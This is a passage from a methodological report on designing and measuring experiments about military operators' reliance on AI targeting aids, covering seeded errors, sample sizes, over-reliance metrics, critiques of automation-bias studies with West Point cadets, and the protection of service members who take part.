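A human wizard should not know the hypothesis, because a wizard who expects hurried operators to fail may answer them differently. The published study should state who the wizard was, what the wizard could see and how often the wizard made mistakes. A robotics study, *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), does this in a table based on published reporting guidelines. The table lists the experimenter as the wizard and has an entry for wizard errors.

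| Source of the output | What researchers control | What it falsifies | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | Version and settings | Error patterns, if the input is simulated | Evaluation before fielding |
| Recorded output | Content, order and timing | The system's reactions to what people do | Experiments with seeded errors |
| Wizard-of-Oz method | Content, within the wizard's script and skill | Speed, consistency and kinds of mistake | Early tests of systems nobody has built |

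For the study of hurried operators, recorded AI output is the best choice because testing the hypothesis requires every operator to see the same wrong label on the same clip. If the result matters for decisions about fielding the system, researchers can follow up with a smaller trial of the real system.

### Planting errors people could catch

Wrongly labeling a figure "armed" tests for errors of commission. To test for errors of omission, designers need to include armed figures that the software fails to mark and give operators a way to report them unprompted. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omissions because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Designers testing other systems need different errors, such as an hour-old position for a bus or a course of action that sends trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them.

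The errors that designers plant in the AI's output should resemble the system's real ones, and test logs are the best place to find those. If the software confuses shovels with rifles at dusk, designers should plant that error in a dusk scene. Participants who see an implausible error, such as a bicycle labelled as a tank at noon, mainly learn that the software is broken.

Designers also have to find out whether participants could detect each error. They can show the clips without labels to a separate group of qualified operators under the same time limit. Suppose the software labels a shovel as a rifle. If 18 out of 20 operators recognise the shovel in six seconds, a participant who sees the wrong label and reports a rifle has probably relied on the software too much. If only ten recognise it, following software that is usually right may be sensible. Kahn and colleagues included both situations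 in their aircraft-recognition task. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the advice. In the hardest, one of the three identifying features was hidden, so the researchers left out the harder rounds when they measured automation bias.

The timing of seeded errors matters because people learn from each error they notice. An operator who sees the software mislabel a shovel as a rifle will probably check the next few labels more closely. Responses to the first seeded error are therefore the best evidence of how people treat software they have no reason to doubt, and researchers should report them separately. The first error should come only after enough correct labels for participants to form a view of the software, and its position should vary between participants so that they can't warn each other when to expect it.

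Some clips are harder than others. If the wrong labels all fall on blurred clips, researchers can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the blur. Half the participants should therefore see a given clip with a wrong label and the other half with a correct one.

The pattern of the AI's errors can change participants' behaviour even when the number of errors stays the same. Lyell and Coiera found that consistent accuracy leads to more automation-bias errors, which suggests that grouping the AI's errors into a single 15-minute period could make participants more alert than they would be with a system whose accuracy is steady.

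### What to tell participants about the AI

Participants who hear "the AI may be wrong" just before the session are likely to go looking for mistakes. Researchers then measure how well people catch errors they expect, which may be much better than how well they catch them on an ordinary shift. Giving no warning is also unrealistic, because armed forces are supposed to train operators in a system's limits.

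Simply describing an adviser differently can change what people do. Kahn and colleagues described the adviser, whether human or AI, either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. West Point cadets changed their answers after advice nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but the description made virtually no difference to a comparable group of civilians.

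Researchers can also vary the briefing. In the drone study, one group could read only the software's tested accuracy. A second could also read that it sometimes makes errors, and a third that it sometimes mistakes long-handled tools for rifles at dusk. All three briefings should take the same time and come from the same person, since participants may take a colonel's warning more seriously than a researcher's. A short quiz would show whether participants took in what their briefing said.

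If the third group catches more shovels and still accepts as many correct labels on rifles, the warning has taught people when to be suspicious. If the group also rejects more of those correct labels, the warning has made people more suspicious in general. Researchers can tell which happened only if the session includes correct labels on similar clips.

The accuracy that researchers state in the briefing has to match the AI's accuracy in the session. If they tell participants that the AI is 95% accurate and a quarter of its labels are wrong, attentive participants will notice and may distrust the researchers as much as the software.

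### Choosing the comparisons

Suppose that operators with the software judge 91 figures in 100 correctly. To interpret that number, researchers need to know how the operators and the software perform separately (these figures are invented):

| Who decides | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80 in 100 |
| Software alone | 95 in 100 |
| Operator with software | 91 in 100 |
| Operator with a human adviser giving the same advice | 88 in 100 |

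A study with only the first and third rows would report a gain of 11 points. The second row shows that operators also rejected enough good advice to lose four of the points the software could have given them. Researchers should compare the kinds of error as well as the totals before concluding that the software should decide alone, because its five errors might all involve farmers with shovels, while the operators' nine might be less serious. They can get the software's score without participants by checking its labels against the ground truth on the same clips.

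Researchers who compare people working with AI to people working alone need to define "alone" carefully. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on target identification, the software still detected objects in the "manual" condition but didn't help people identify them. The comparison therefore isolates the value of advice about what an object is and doesn't measure the value of having software find it.

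Comparing an AI adviser with a human one can show whether people respond to AI in particular or to advice in general. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work with either a human adviser or a robot for three months. Both kinds of adviser gave identical support in command-and-control tasks. The cadets then answered a written dilemma about soldiers' and civilians' lives, after which their adviser recommended minimising total deaths. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser then changed their answers, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot.

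The two percentages are almost identical, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no comparison group that received no advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again.

Whether an AI looks like an adequate replacement for a human teammate can also depend on which human team researchers compare it with. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* reviews a drone-control study in which teams with one artificial member performed as well as teams of novices but worse than a team with an expert.

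Random assignment keeps the groups with and without the AI comparable. If operators choose their own group, those who like new technology may all end up with the AI. Researchers can sort people by experience and then let a computer divide each level at random, so that veterans don't cluster in one group by chance. When a whole headquarters shares the AI, researchers have to assign whole headquarters rather than individuals.

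Researchers can also put each person through every condition, so that everyone serves as their own comparison. Practice can then distort the comparison, as in Kass's sensor example. Practice rounds before the scored ones help, and Kahn and colleagues gave participants five, without time pressure and with immediate feedback. Counterbalancing, which means giving the conditions in different orders to different people, deals with much of the rest. Four conditions, A to D, have 24 possible orders, but four are enough:

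A B D C

B C A D

C D B A

D A C B

Across the four orders, each condition appears once in each position and once directly after every other condition. The number of participants should be a multiple of four. Researchers should also rotate the clips among the conditions, so that nobody sees the same one twice.

In Tossell and colleagues' study, every adviser first recommended minimizing total deaths and then recommended protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers after the first recommendation, 28 changed them again after the second. They may have found the second argument more persuasive, or they may have followed whatever advice came last. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order would have helped separate these explanations.

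Counterbalancing fails when one condition permanently changes people. An operator who spends an hour with the software may learn from its boxes where armed men tend to appear, and will still know this when the boxes are gone. Using separate groups is safer in that case, but this requires more people.

### How many people and how many errors

Suppose researchers expect wrong labels to mislead operators 18% of the time after an ordinary briefing and 8% of the time if they also get special training. Kahn and colleagues estimated roughly these rates for civilians and West Point cadets.

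Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. They also usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as they expect. The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.18 and p₂ = 0.08:

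n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.0736) / 0.01 ≈ 174

Each group therefore needs 174 trials with wrong advice. Trials with correct advice don't count towards this number, so if the software is wrong once in 20 trials, each group needs 3,480 trials in total (174 × 20). At 30 seconds per trial, that is 29 hours of judging clips per group.

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, an operator who follows one wrong label is more likely to follow the next. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. At 0, two answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from two strangers, and at 1 they are always the same. The design effect shows how many times more trials researchers need as a result:

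design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of wrong-advice trials per person and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With five trials per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group then needs 174 × 1.8 ≈ 313 wrong-advice trials, or 63 people with five trials each, for a total of 126 people across both groups.

| Wrong labels per person | People per group | Labels per person if 1 in 20 is wrong | Labels per person if 1 in 4 is wrong |
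|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 105 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 63 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 49 | 200 | 40 |
| 20 | 42 | 400 | 80 |

Lengthening sessions soon does little to reduce the number of people needed. Showing each operator 20 wrong labels instead of five quadruples their work but reduces each group by only 21 people. With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs at least 35 people (174 × 0.2, rounded up), however many labels each person sees.

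These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. With five wrong labels per person, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the number from 63 to 105 people per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 13% versus 8%, would require even more people. Each group would need about 590 wrong-advice trials, or more than 200 people at the original correlation. Researchers should therefore try several plausible values before they book the simulator.

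The original hypothesis about hurried operators needs a different calculation because it compares the label's effect at two time limits. To detect the 20-point gap in the earlier invented results, researchers would need about 150 trials of unarmed figures in each of the four combinations of time limit and label, before allowing for clustering.

Few armed forces can spare 126 qualified operators. Wong and colleagues suggest running studies with students, Navy civilians and active-duty sailors nearly in parallel. The larger student studies identify promising approaches, and the smaller studies with experienced people test them. Students can help researchers choose between two screen layouts, but their error rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among sailors.

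Raising the software's error rate lets researchers observe errors sooner, but it can reverse what operators ought to do. With one label in four wrong, an operator meets five errors in 20 labels, which takes ten minutes instead of 50. Suppose operators judge 80 figures in 100 correctly on their own. When they can't see clearly, they should generally defer to software that is right 95 times in 100, but they should trust their own eyes more than software that is right only 75 times. Operators who realise this and ignore the labels are behaving sensibly, but the researchers would learn little about how they would treat the better software.

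An error rate of one in ten is a reasonable compromise in this example. Each operator sees five wrong labels among 50 in 25 minutes, and the software is still more accurate than the operator. Researchers can check this choice by giving another group the realistic rate of one in 20 and comparing how often each group follows its first wrong label. If the group with fewer errors follows it much more often, the main study has underestimated how often people would follow wrong labels in practice.

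If each person sees only one wrong label, researchers can keep the error rate realistic and the session short, but they need 174 people per group. That is too many for most simulators, though feasible for a survey task.

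## Measuring reliance, judgement and control

Suppose an operator in the drone study judges 50 figures, 45 with correct labels and five with wrong ones, and agrees with the software 46 times. She may be excellent, having followed every correct label and only one wrong one. Or she may have followed all five wrong labels and rejected four correct ones. To tell the difference, researchers have to sort each decision into one of four cells:

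| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

### Errors per opportunity

The careless operator accepted all five of the wrong figures she was shown, so her error rate per opportunity was 100%. Dividing her five errors by all 50 figures gives a rate of 10%, which sounds tolerable only because it includes 45 figures on which she could not have made that mistake.

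Researchers can define an opportunity more strictly if participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, and right advice can rescue only a person whose first answer was wrong. The two rates are then:

over-reliance = (times people dropped a right answer for wrong advice) / (times wrong advice contradicted a right answer)

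under-reliance = (times people kept a wrong answer despite right advice) / (times right advice contradicted a wrong answer)

Both formulas exclude rounds in which the advice matches the person's first answer. Researchers should still report how often the person and the software made the same mistake, because checking only the disagreements will miss these errors.

Asking for a first answer has a cost. People who have committed themselves may defend their answer, and on a real screen the label usually appears along with the figure. The alternative is to compare people who see a wrong label with people who see none:

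share misled = (error rate with a wrong label − error rate with no label) / (1 − error rate with no label)

In the earlier invented results, hurried operators made errors on 60% of figures with a wrong label and 30% with no label. The wrong label spoiled 43% (0.30 / 0.70) of decisions that would otherwise have been right. With 20 seconds to decide, the share was 12% (0.10 / 0.85). These shares assume that a wrong label never prompts anyone to find the right answer.

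### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In a simple task, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

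Each participant did five easier rounds and five harder ones. A computer assigned each round at random to one of nine conditions. Eight conditions were different combinations of the type of adviser, the description of its testing and whether its advice was right. In the ninth, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected this rate to depend on people's background in AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They suggest that beginners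 avoid AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most background are better calibrated.

The switching rate alone cannot establish that. It counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong alike, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experienced people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn also report that, among people who did poorly in the practice rounds, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But this accuracy measure is the share of switches that were improvements, so someone who rejected nine good corrections and accepted the tenth would score 100%.

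### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

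The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it:

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference in following wrong advice is statistically significant, but the difference in rejecting right advice is not. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but equally reluctant to accept good advice.

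Both conclusions depend on which rounds are in the denominator. The paper says the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The following arithmetic is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The same calculation gives 1,560 for the civilians. Because the advice was right at random half the time, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate those answers were. That would be only about 262 contradictions for the cadets and 780 for the civilians.

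The published totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. If they include all those rounds, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received matching AI advice and kept the answer may have counted as "rejecting" correct advice.

A second analysis in the paper supports this reading. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 870 rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. It estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%, and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). Halving the denominators in the first analysis, to leave only the wrong advice, gives almost the same rates:

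| Rounds in the denominator | Wrong advice followed: cadets | Wrong advice followed: civilians | Right advice "rejected": cadets | Right advice "rejected": civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 516 and 1,592 | 3.9% | 9.0% | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Only rounds with that kind of advice | 8% | 18% | 89% | 90% |
| Only rounds where that advice contradicted the first answer | 10% | 35% | 51% | 80% |

The bottom row uses the strict formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance, with the added assumption that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as answers in the practice rounds, where cadets averaged 77% correct and civilians 52%. If both groups' first answers had instead been right 80% of the time, cadets would have rejected about 44% of the corrections they needed and civilians about 51%.

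The finding about wrong advice holds under these changes. Even if the civilians had got every first answer right and the cadets had guessed, the civilians' rate would be 18% and the cadets' 16%. The finding of equal "aversion" is much less certain, because most of those rejections may have been people keeping an answthat the AI had just confirmed. The trial-level data would settle whether they were.

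A similar problem may explain why the paper reports two different sets of switching rates. Its summary tables show that cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice and civilians in 23%, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, about half those rates.

"Aversion" is a questionable term for this behaviour. It implies rejecting an adviser despite evidence that it is more reliable. This adviser was right only half the time, even when the researchers described it as extensively tested, so a cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft alone would have done worse by always following it. Participants could not have known this, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, before the adviser appeared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the AI.

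The civilians' low practice scores are also a problem. They averaged 52% with no time limit, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so they had either barely learned the task or were not trying very hard. People who cannot recognise an aircraft have little reason to stand by their first answer. After adjusting for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower than the civilians'. But a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

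The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the study's design can support. Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign cadets to AI training. The cadets were also more likely than the civilians to be men (72% against 43%) and to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, but they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. An experiment could test this by giving half of a year's cadets an AI course before the task and the other half the same course afterwards. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative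 of the average military right now".

### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime research on radar, can show whether a warning has made people better at spotting the software's mistakes or only more suspicious in general. In its usual form, *H* is the hit rate, the share of armed figures that an operator reports as armed, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of unarmed figures that the operator reports as armed. The theory then gives two numbers:

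sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling armed figures from unarmed ones. A negative *c* means the operator leans towards reporting "armed".

Suppose an operator without the software reports 80% of armed figures and 20% of unarmed ones as armed. With the software, the rates are 90% and 35%. Her d′ stays at about 1.7, so she is no better at telling armed figures from unarmed ones. She finds more of the weapons because the software has made her more willing to report any figure as armed, which moves *c* from 0 to −0.45.

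The same formulas can measure how well people judge advice. *H* becomes the share of right labels that they follow, and *F* the share of wrong labels that they follow. In this invented example, two different warnings reduce the second figure equally:

| | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| "The software makes mistakes" | 85% | 36% | 1.39 | −0.34 |
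| "It mistakes long tools for rifles at dusk" | 95% | 36% | 2.00 | −0.64 |

The general warning made operators follow fewer labels, whether right or wrong, while the specific warning helped them tell which labels to doubt. The two warnings would have looked equally good in a study that measured only how often operators followed wrong labels.

These formulas need enough trials of each kind. An operator who catches all five wrong labels has an error rate of zero, for which *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add half an error to the count and one trial to the total, which makes the rate 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. With so few trials, this correction changes the result a lot. The standard version of the theory also assumes that the evidence varies equally for armed and unarmed figures.

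The best value of *c* depends on how common threats are and how much harm each kind of error does. An operator protecting a patrol from an expected ambush has reason to report doubtful figures, while one watching a market where one person in 500 is armed has reason to hold back. Researchers should therefore work out which value suits the situation before they call someone's response bias a fault.

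### Whether the pair beats its better half

Armed forces usually buy decision support in the hope that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone. The test is:

team gain = accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the better of the two alone

In the earlier example, operators alone judged 80% of figures correctly, the software alone 95%, and the two together 91%, so the team gain is −4 percentage points.

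The possible gain depends on how often the person and the software fail on the same cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of figures (0.20 × 0.05), so an operator who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed could reach 99%. If the operator also got all five of the software's errors wrong, the pair could not exceed 95%, however well the operator judged the advice. Researchers can calculate this limit before the main study by testing people and the software separately on the same clips.

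The formula counts every error equally and leaves out people's legal duties. If one kind of error is worse, researchers can give each kind a weight and compare total harm instead of accuracy.

Test and evaluation has focused on how well the technical product performs, and much less on how it fits with its operators, according to Singh and Szajnfarber's *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025). The Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI systems during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), now lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing will be critical.

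### What people noticed and how hard they worked

Accuracy scores show that an operator followed a wrong label, but not why. She may have misread the scene, been too busy to look, or looked and believed the software anyway. Each explanation needs a different remedy, so researchers also measure what happens before the decision.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The controller freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment and blanks the screens. Participants then answer short questions, such as where a particular man is, whether he threatens the patrol, and where he will be in ten seconds. Researchers score the answers against the ground truth.

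Researchers could freeze the USS Vincennes simulator and ask each team member whether the approaching aircraft is climbing or descending. The answers would show who had accepted the false report of a descent before anyone fired. But this method, SAGAT, tests what people can remember, and a competent operator may not memorise an altitude she can quickly read from the screen. Another method leaves the screens on and times how quickly people find the answer. Both methods interrupt the work, and a question about altitude may lead people to watch altitude for the rest of the session. It is also nearly impossible for controllers to freeze a live exercise.

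For workload, the usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, participants rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version they also compare the six in pairs, choosing which contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a participant chooses an item is its weight:

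workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings. Either way, one number covers the whole task. Twenty quiet minutes and 30 frantic seconds may average out to "moderate", even if the operator made a wrong approval in those 30 seconds. A low score is also ambiguous, because the software may have taken over the tedious work or the operator may have stopped checking the software.

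Logs of checking behaviour are a more direct measure. Researchers can count how often the operator zoomed in, opened the source film or asked for a second drone, and divide by the number of cases in which she could have. It is most useful to compare these rates for right and wrong labels. An operator who opens the film for 20% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones has some sense of when to doubt them, whereas one who opens it for 30% of each is checking at random.

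The log also shows who never saw the contrary evidence and who saw it but deferred to the software. A faster link to the film might help the first group but not the second, who may need better knowledge of the software's limits or more authority to disagree. However, logs miss checks that leave no trace, such as a careful look at the picture already on the screen.

Eye tracking can fill part of that gap. A camera records where the operator looks, so researchers can see whether her gaze reached the man's hands before she answered and how long it stayed there. The recording cannot show whether she took in what she saw, because people sometimes look straight at an object and fail to notice it, particularly when they expect something else. Trackers also lose data when people turn to a colleague or wear certain glasses, and these losses may come at the busiest moments.

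Response time is easy to collect but also easy to misread. A quick approval may mean that the operator didn't think, or that the rifle in the clip was obvious. Researchers should compare times on the same clip with and without the AI's label. If people take four seconds without the label and one second with it, the label has replaced some of their looking. A single time can be enough to show that the operator didn't watch the source film, for example when the film takes three seconds to load and the approval came after two.

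### Why stated trust is a poor guide

Trust questionnaires ask whether people find a system reliable or would depend on it. They are quick to administer, but a command can easily mistake a good score for evidence that people use the system well.

The West Point results show how far people's answers about AI can differ from their behaviour. Cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on an index of trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues modelled the rounds with wrong advice and found no detectable relationship between a person's attitudes to AI and their chance of following the advice.

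One reason is that the index measured attitudes to AI in general, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting". A person can be excited about AI and still doubt this program's labels at dusk. The cadets' answers to individual questions are consistent with this. Cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial uses outnumbered those who disagreed by nearly 88 percentage points, compared with 72.5 points among the civilians. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

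Trust is also only one influence on a decision. An operator who rates the software 3 out of 10 may still accept nearly every label on a blurred feed because she has six seconds and no better information, while one who rates it 9 may often overrule it because she trusts her own eyes more. In the nine-country study, people who got none of the practice rounds right switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

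Even in that much larger sample, the link between trust and reliance is unclear. Horowitz and Kahn report that more trusting people switched more often, and a plot of the averages supports this. But in their regressions, which also account for AI background and other factors, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative. Trusting people also tended to know more about AI, so the effects of trust and knowledge are hard to separate. The way the researchers coded the attitude score could also matter.

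A better question calls for a prediction that researchers can check, such as "How many of the next 20 labels do you expect to be wrong?" If an operator says one and the true number is five, she greatly overestimates how accurate the labels are. If she says five but still accepts all 20, her expectation is accurate and something is keeping her from acting on it, perhaps the time limit or the consequences of rejecting a label.

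### Measuring control

A person's control over a use of force depends partly on conditions that designers set in advance, such as time, information and authority. To judge whether the person actually exercised control, researchers have to look at what happened when the software was wrong.

Researchers can start with overrides, which include refusing a target nomination, correcting a label and stopping an attack after approval. They need two rates:

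attempt rate = (warranted overrides that people attempted) / (occasions that warranted one)

success rate = (attempts that took effect in time) / (warranted overrides that people attempted)

An occasion warrants an override if the information within reach showed that the software was wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of catchable errors that people stopped. In this invented comparison, two headquarters each face 40 such errors:

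| | Attempts | Attempt rate | Successful | Success rate | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters A | 10 | 25% | 9 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Headquarters B | 30 | 75% | 9 | 30% | 22.5% |

A log of only successful overrides would show no difference between headquarters A and B. In headquarters A, people seldom noticed the errors or seldom objected, so training or a clearer display might help. People in headquarters B noticed most of the errors but could not get the decision changed. More training there would mainly produce more failed objections, so the command should look at its procedures and software instead.

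Failed attempts to intervene are easy to miss. The software may record a cancellation that it accepted but discard one that arrived too late. Many attempts are only spoken. On the Vincennes, for example, someone warned that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the warning by raising his hand. Researchers need observers or voice recordings to capture these attempts. They also need a rule, written beforehand, on what counts as an attempt, because "Are we sure about that?" might be an objection or a routine question.

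Researchers should count unwarranted overrides as well, because a staff that cancels everything would have a perfect attempt rate.

Researchers can measure people's sense of control separately by asking participants, after each decision, how far they felt that it was theirs. Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, a tone follows a fraction of a second later, and the participant estimates the time between the two. People tend to give shorter estimates when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. Some studies use this effect to test whether automation weakens the sense of agency, though psychologists dispute whether it reflects agency or only a belief that one event caused the other. The measure also requires a tone after a precisely timed action, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than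 in a headquarters.

Neither method shows whether the person influenced the decision. An officer who clicks "approve" on 60 nominations may feel fully in charge, even if the software would have produced the same list without her. Researchers should compare felt agency with override rates and report any mismatch. For example, a commander who reports strong control in a headquarters that stops 22.5% of catchable errors has a false sense of security.

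Participants' explanations can show whether they understood what they were approving, provided researchers collect them before participants learn the outcome, which can affect how they remember the decision. When participants decide, researchers can ask them "Why?" and "What would have changed your mind?", with a one-sentence answer to each.

Scorers who don't know the outcome then compare the answers with the log to check whether the facts the participant cites were true and whether she had seen them. "The software gave it 91%" is an honest reason, but it shows no independent judgement. "Soldiers boarded at 07:40" is better evidence of judgement, especially if she adds that the film is more than two hours old.

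People can give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Researchers can test for this with a matched case. If an operator says she reported a man as armed because he held an object at his shoulder, a later clip can show a similar man with the same AI label but with the object at his side. If she reports him as armed too, and again gives a plausible reason, the label was probably the main reason for both reports.

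Asking participants to explain their decisions takes time and may improve the decisions that researchers are trying to observe, since people who expect to justify themselves tend to make fewer errors. Researchers can limit this effect by asking after a random one in five decisions, though participants who know they may be asked could still take more care throughout. Researchers could measure how much difference the questions make by including a comparison group that is never asked.

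## Protecting the people who take part

The logs that researchers use to measure reliance on AI also record which operator approved a simulated strike on a farmer without checking. In an armed force, the people who decide on that operator's promotion may want to see those logs. Researchers therefore have to protect participants from harm caused by the study's records as well as by the session itself.

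### Why consent is harder in a hierarchy

*Designing research on concussion treatment in the military setting* warns that junior service members may feel obliged to join studies their superiors praise. For example, if a colonel tells a unit that a study of new targeting software starts on Monday and that taking part is voluntary, a corporal who has spent years learning to anticipate what colonels want may still hear an order. Ethicists call this "institutional vulnerability", and *Vulnerability in Research* places both soldiers and prisoners in this category.

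Peers also create pressure to take part, because if a simulator needs a crew of six, one refusal cancels the session for the other five. Even a small reward, like the course credit at West Point, can make taking part feel compulsory when it comes from the people who give the grades. Operators who take part also risk a bad score, and declining may make them look afraid of getting one.

A low refusal rate doesn't show whether people felt free to refuse. Researchers running a malaria vaccine trial in an Indonesian army battalion asked commanders to make sure that nobody ordered soldiers to join or ostracised those who declined. A physician then sought consent in a private room, with only an invited witness of equal or lower rank present. *Implementation of a Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Live Attenuated Malaria Sporozoite Vaccines* reports that one of 380 soldiers declined. The others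 may have wanted to take part, or they may have doubted that the room was private. An anonymous question afterwards, such as "What did you think would happen if you said no?", would help distinguish these explanations.

### Safeguards, from review to storage

Independent ethics review comes first, but a team can avoid it by calling its study an "equipment evaluation". The British directive, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants Part 1* (2024), counts people who test equipment as research participants only if a key output is the equipment's effect on them and the team collects human data, such as behavioural data. The accompanying guidance, *JSP 536 Part 2* (2022), allows an equipment evaluation to record data such as time to acquire a target, mental workload and procedural errors without review.

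Two trials of a targeting aid could therefore record the same data and put the operators' careers at equal risk, but only the one described as a study of operators would need review. British teams may request a review even when the rules do not require one, and they should do so whenever someone could tell from the log who made a mistake. Researchers who want to reuse personal data from a training exercise need a review if the trainees never consented to research.

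Recruitment should take place outside the chain of command. The commander can release people from duty for an hour and leave the room before a civilian with no authority over them explains the study. If those who decline spend the hour reading next door instead of returning to duty, the commander can't identify them from the duty roster. People in Britain normally get at least 24 hours to decide whether to take part. British researchers also have to leave ranks off the contact details they give participants, which may make it easier for a corporal to complain.

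Participants need the same privacy when they withdraw, because the whole crew notices when an operator walks out of a simulator. Designers can give everyone a silent button that alerts the experimenter, who then ends the run for the whole crew with the usual closing message. Participants also need to know how long they have to withdraw their data, because researchers can't find one person's answers after destroying the list that links names to codes.

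Someone outside the unit should hold that list until then, and none of the data should go into personnel files. Codes alone do not make people anonymous. In a headquarters with only one legal adviser, "legal adviser, 12 years' service" identifies that person even without a name. Commanders should receive only combined results for groups of, say, at least ten people.

This promise is hard to keep when an operator who deploys next week follows four of the five wrong labels. Telling the commander would break the promise and discourage future volunteers, but saying nothing could endanger civilians. Five labels are too few to judge one person reliably. A reasonable compromise is to give each operator their own result in private, offer everyone more practice, and tell the commander how the group did.

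Participants should be told about any exceptions to confidentiality before they agree to take part. The Ministry of Defence's *MODREC Application Form* (2026) requires British applicants to plan for disclosures of crime or professional misconduct. For example, an officer who makes a mistake involving a simulated bus might remark that his unit once made the same mistake with a real one.

### Rules in three countries

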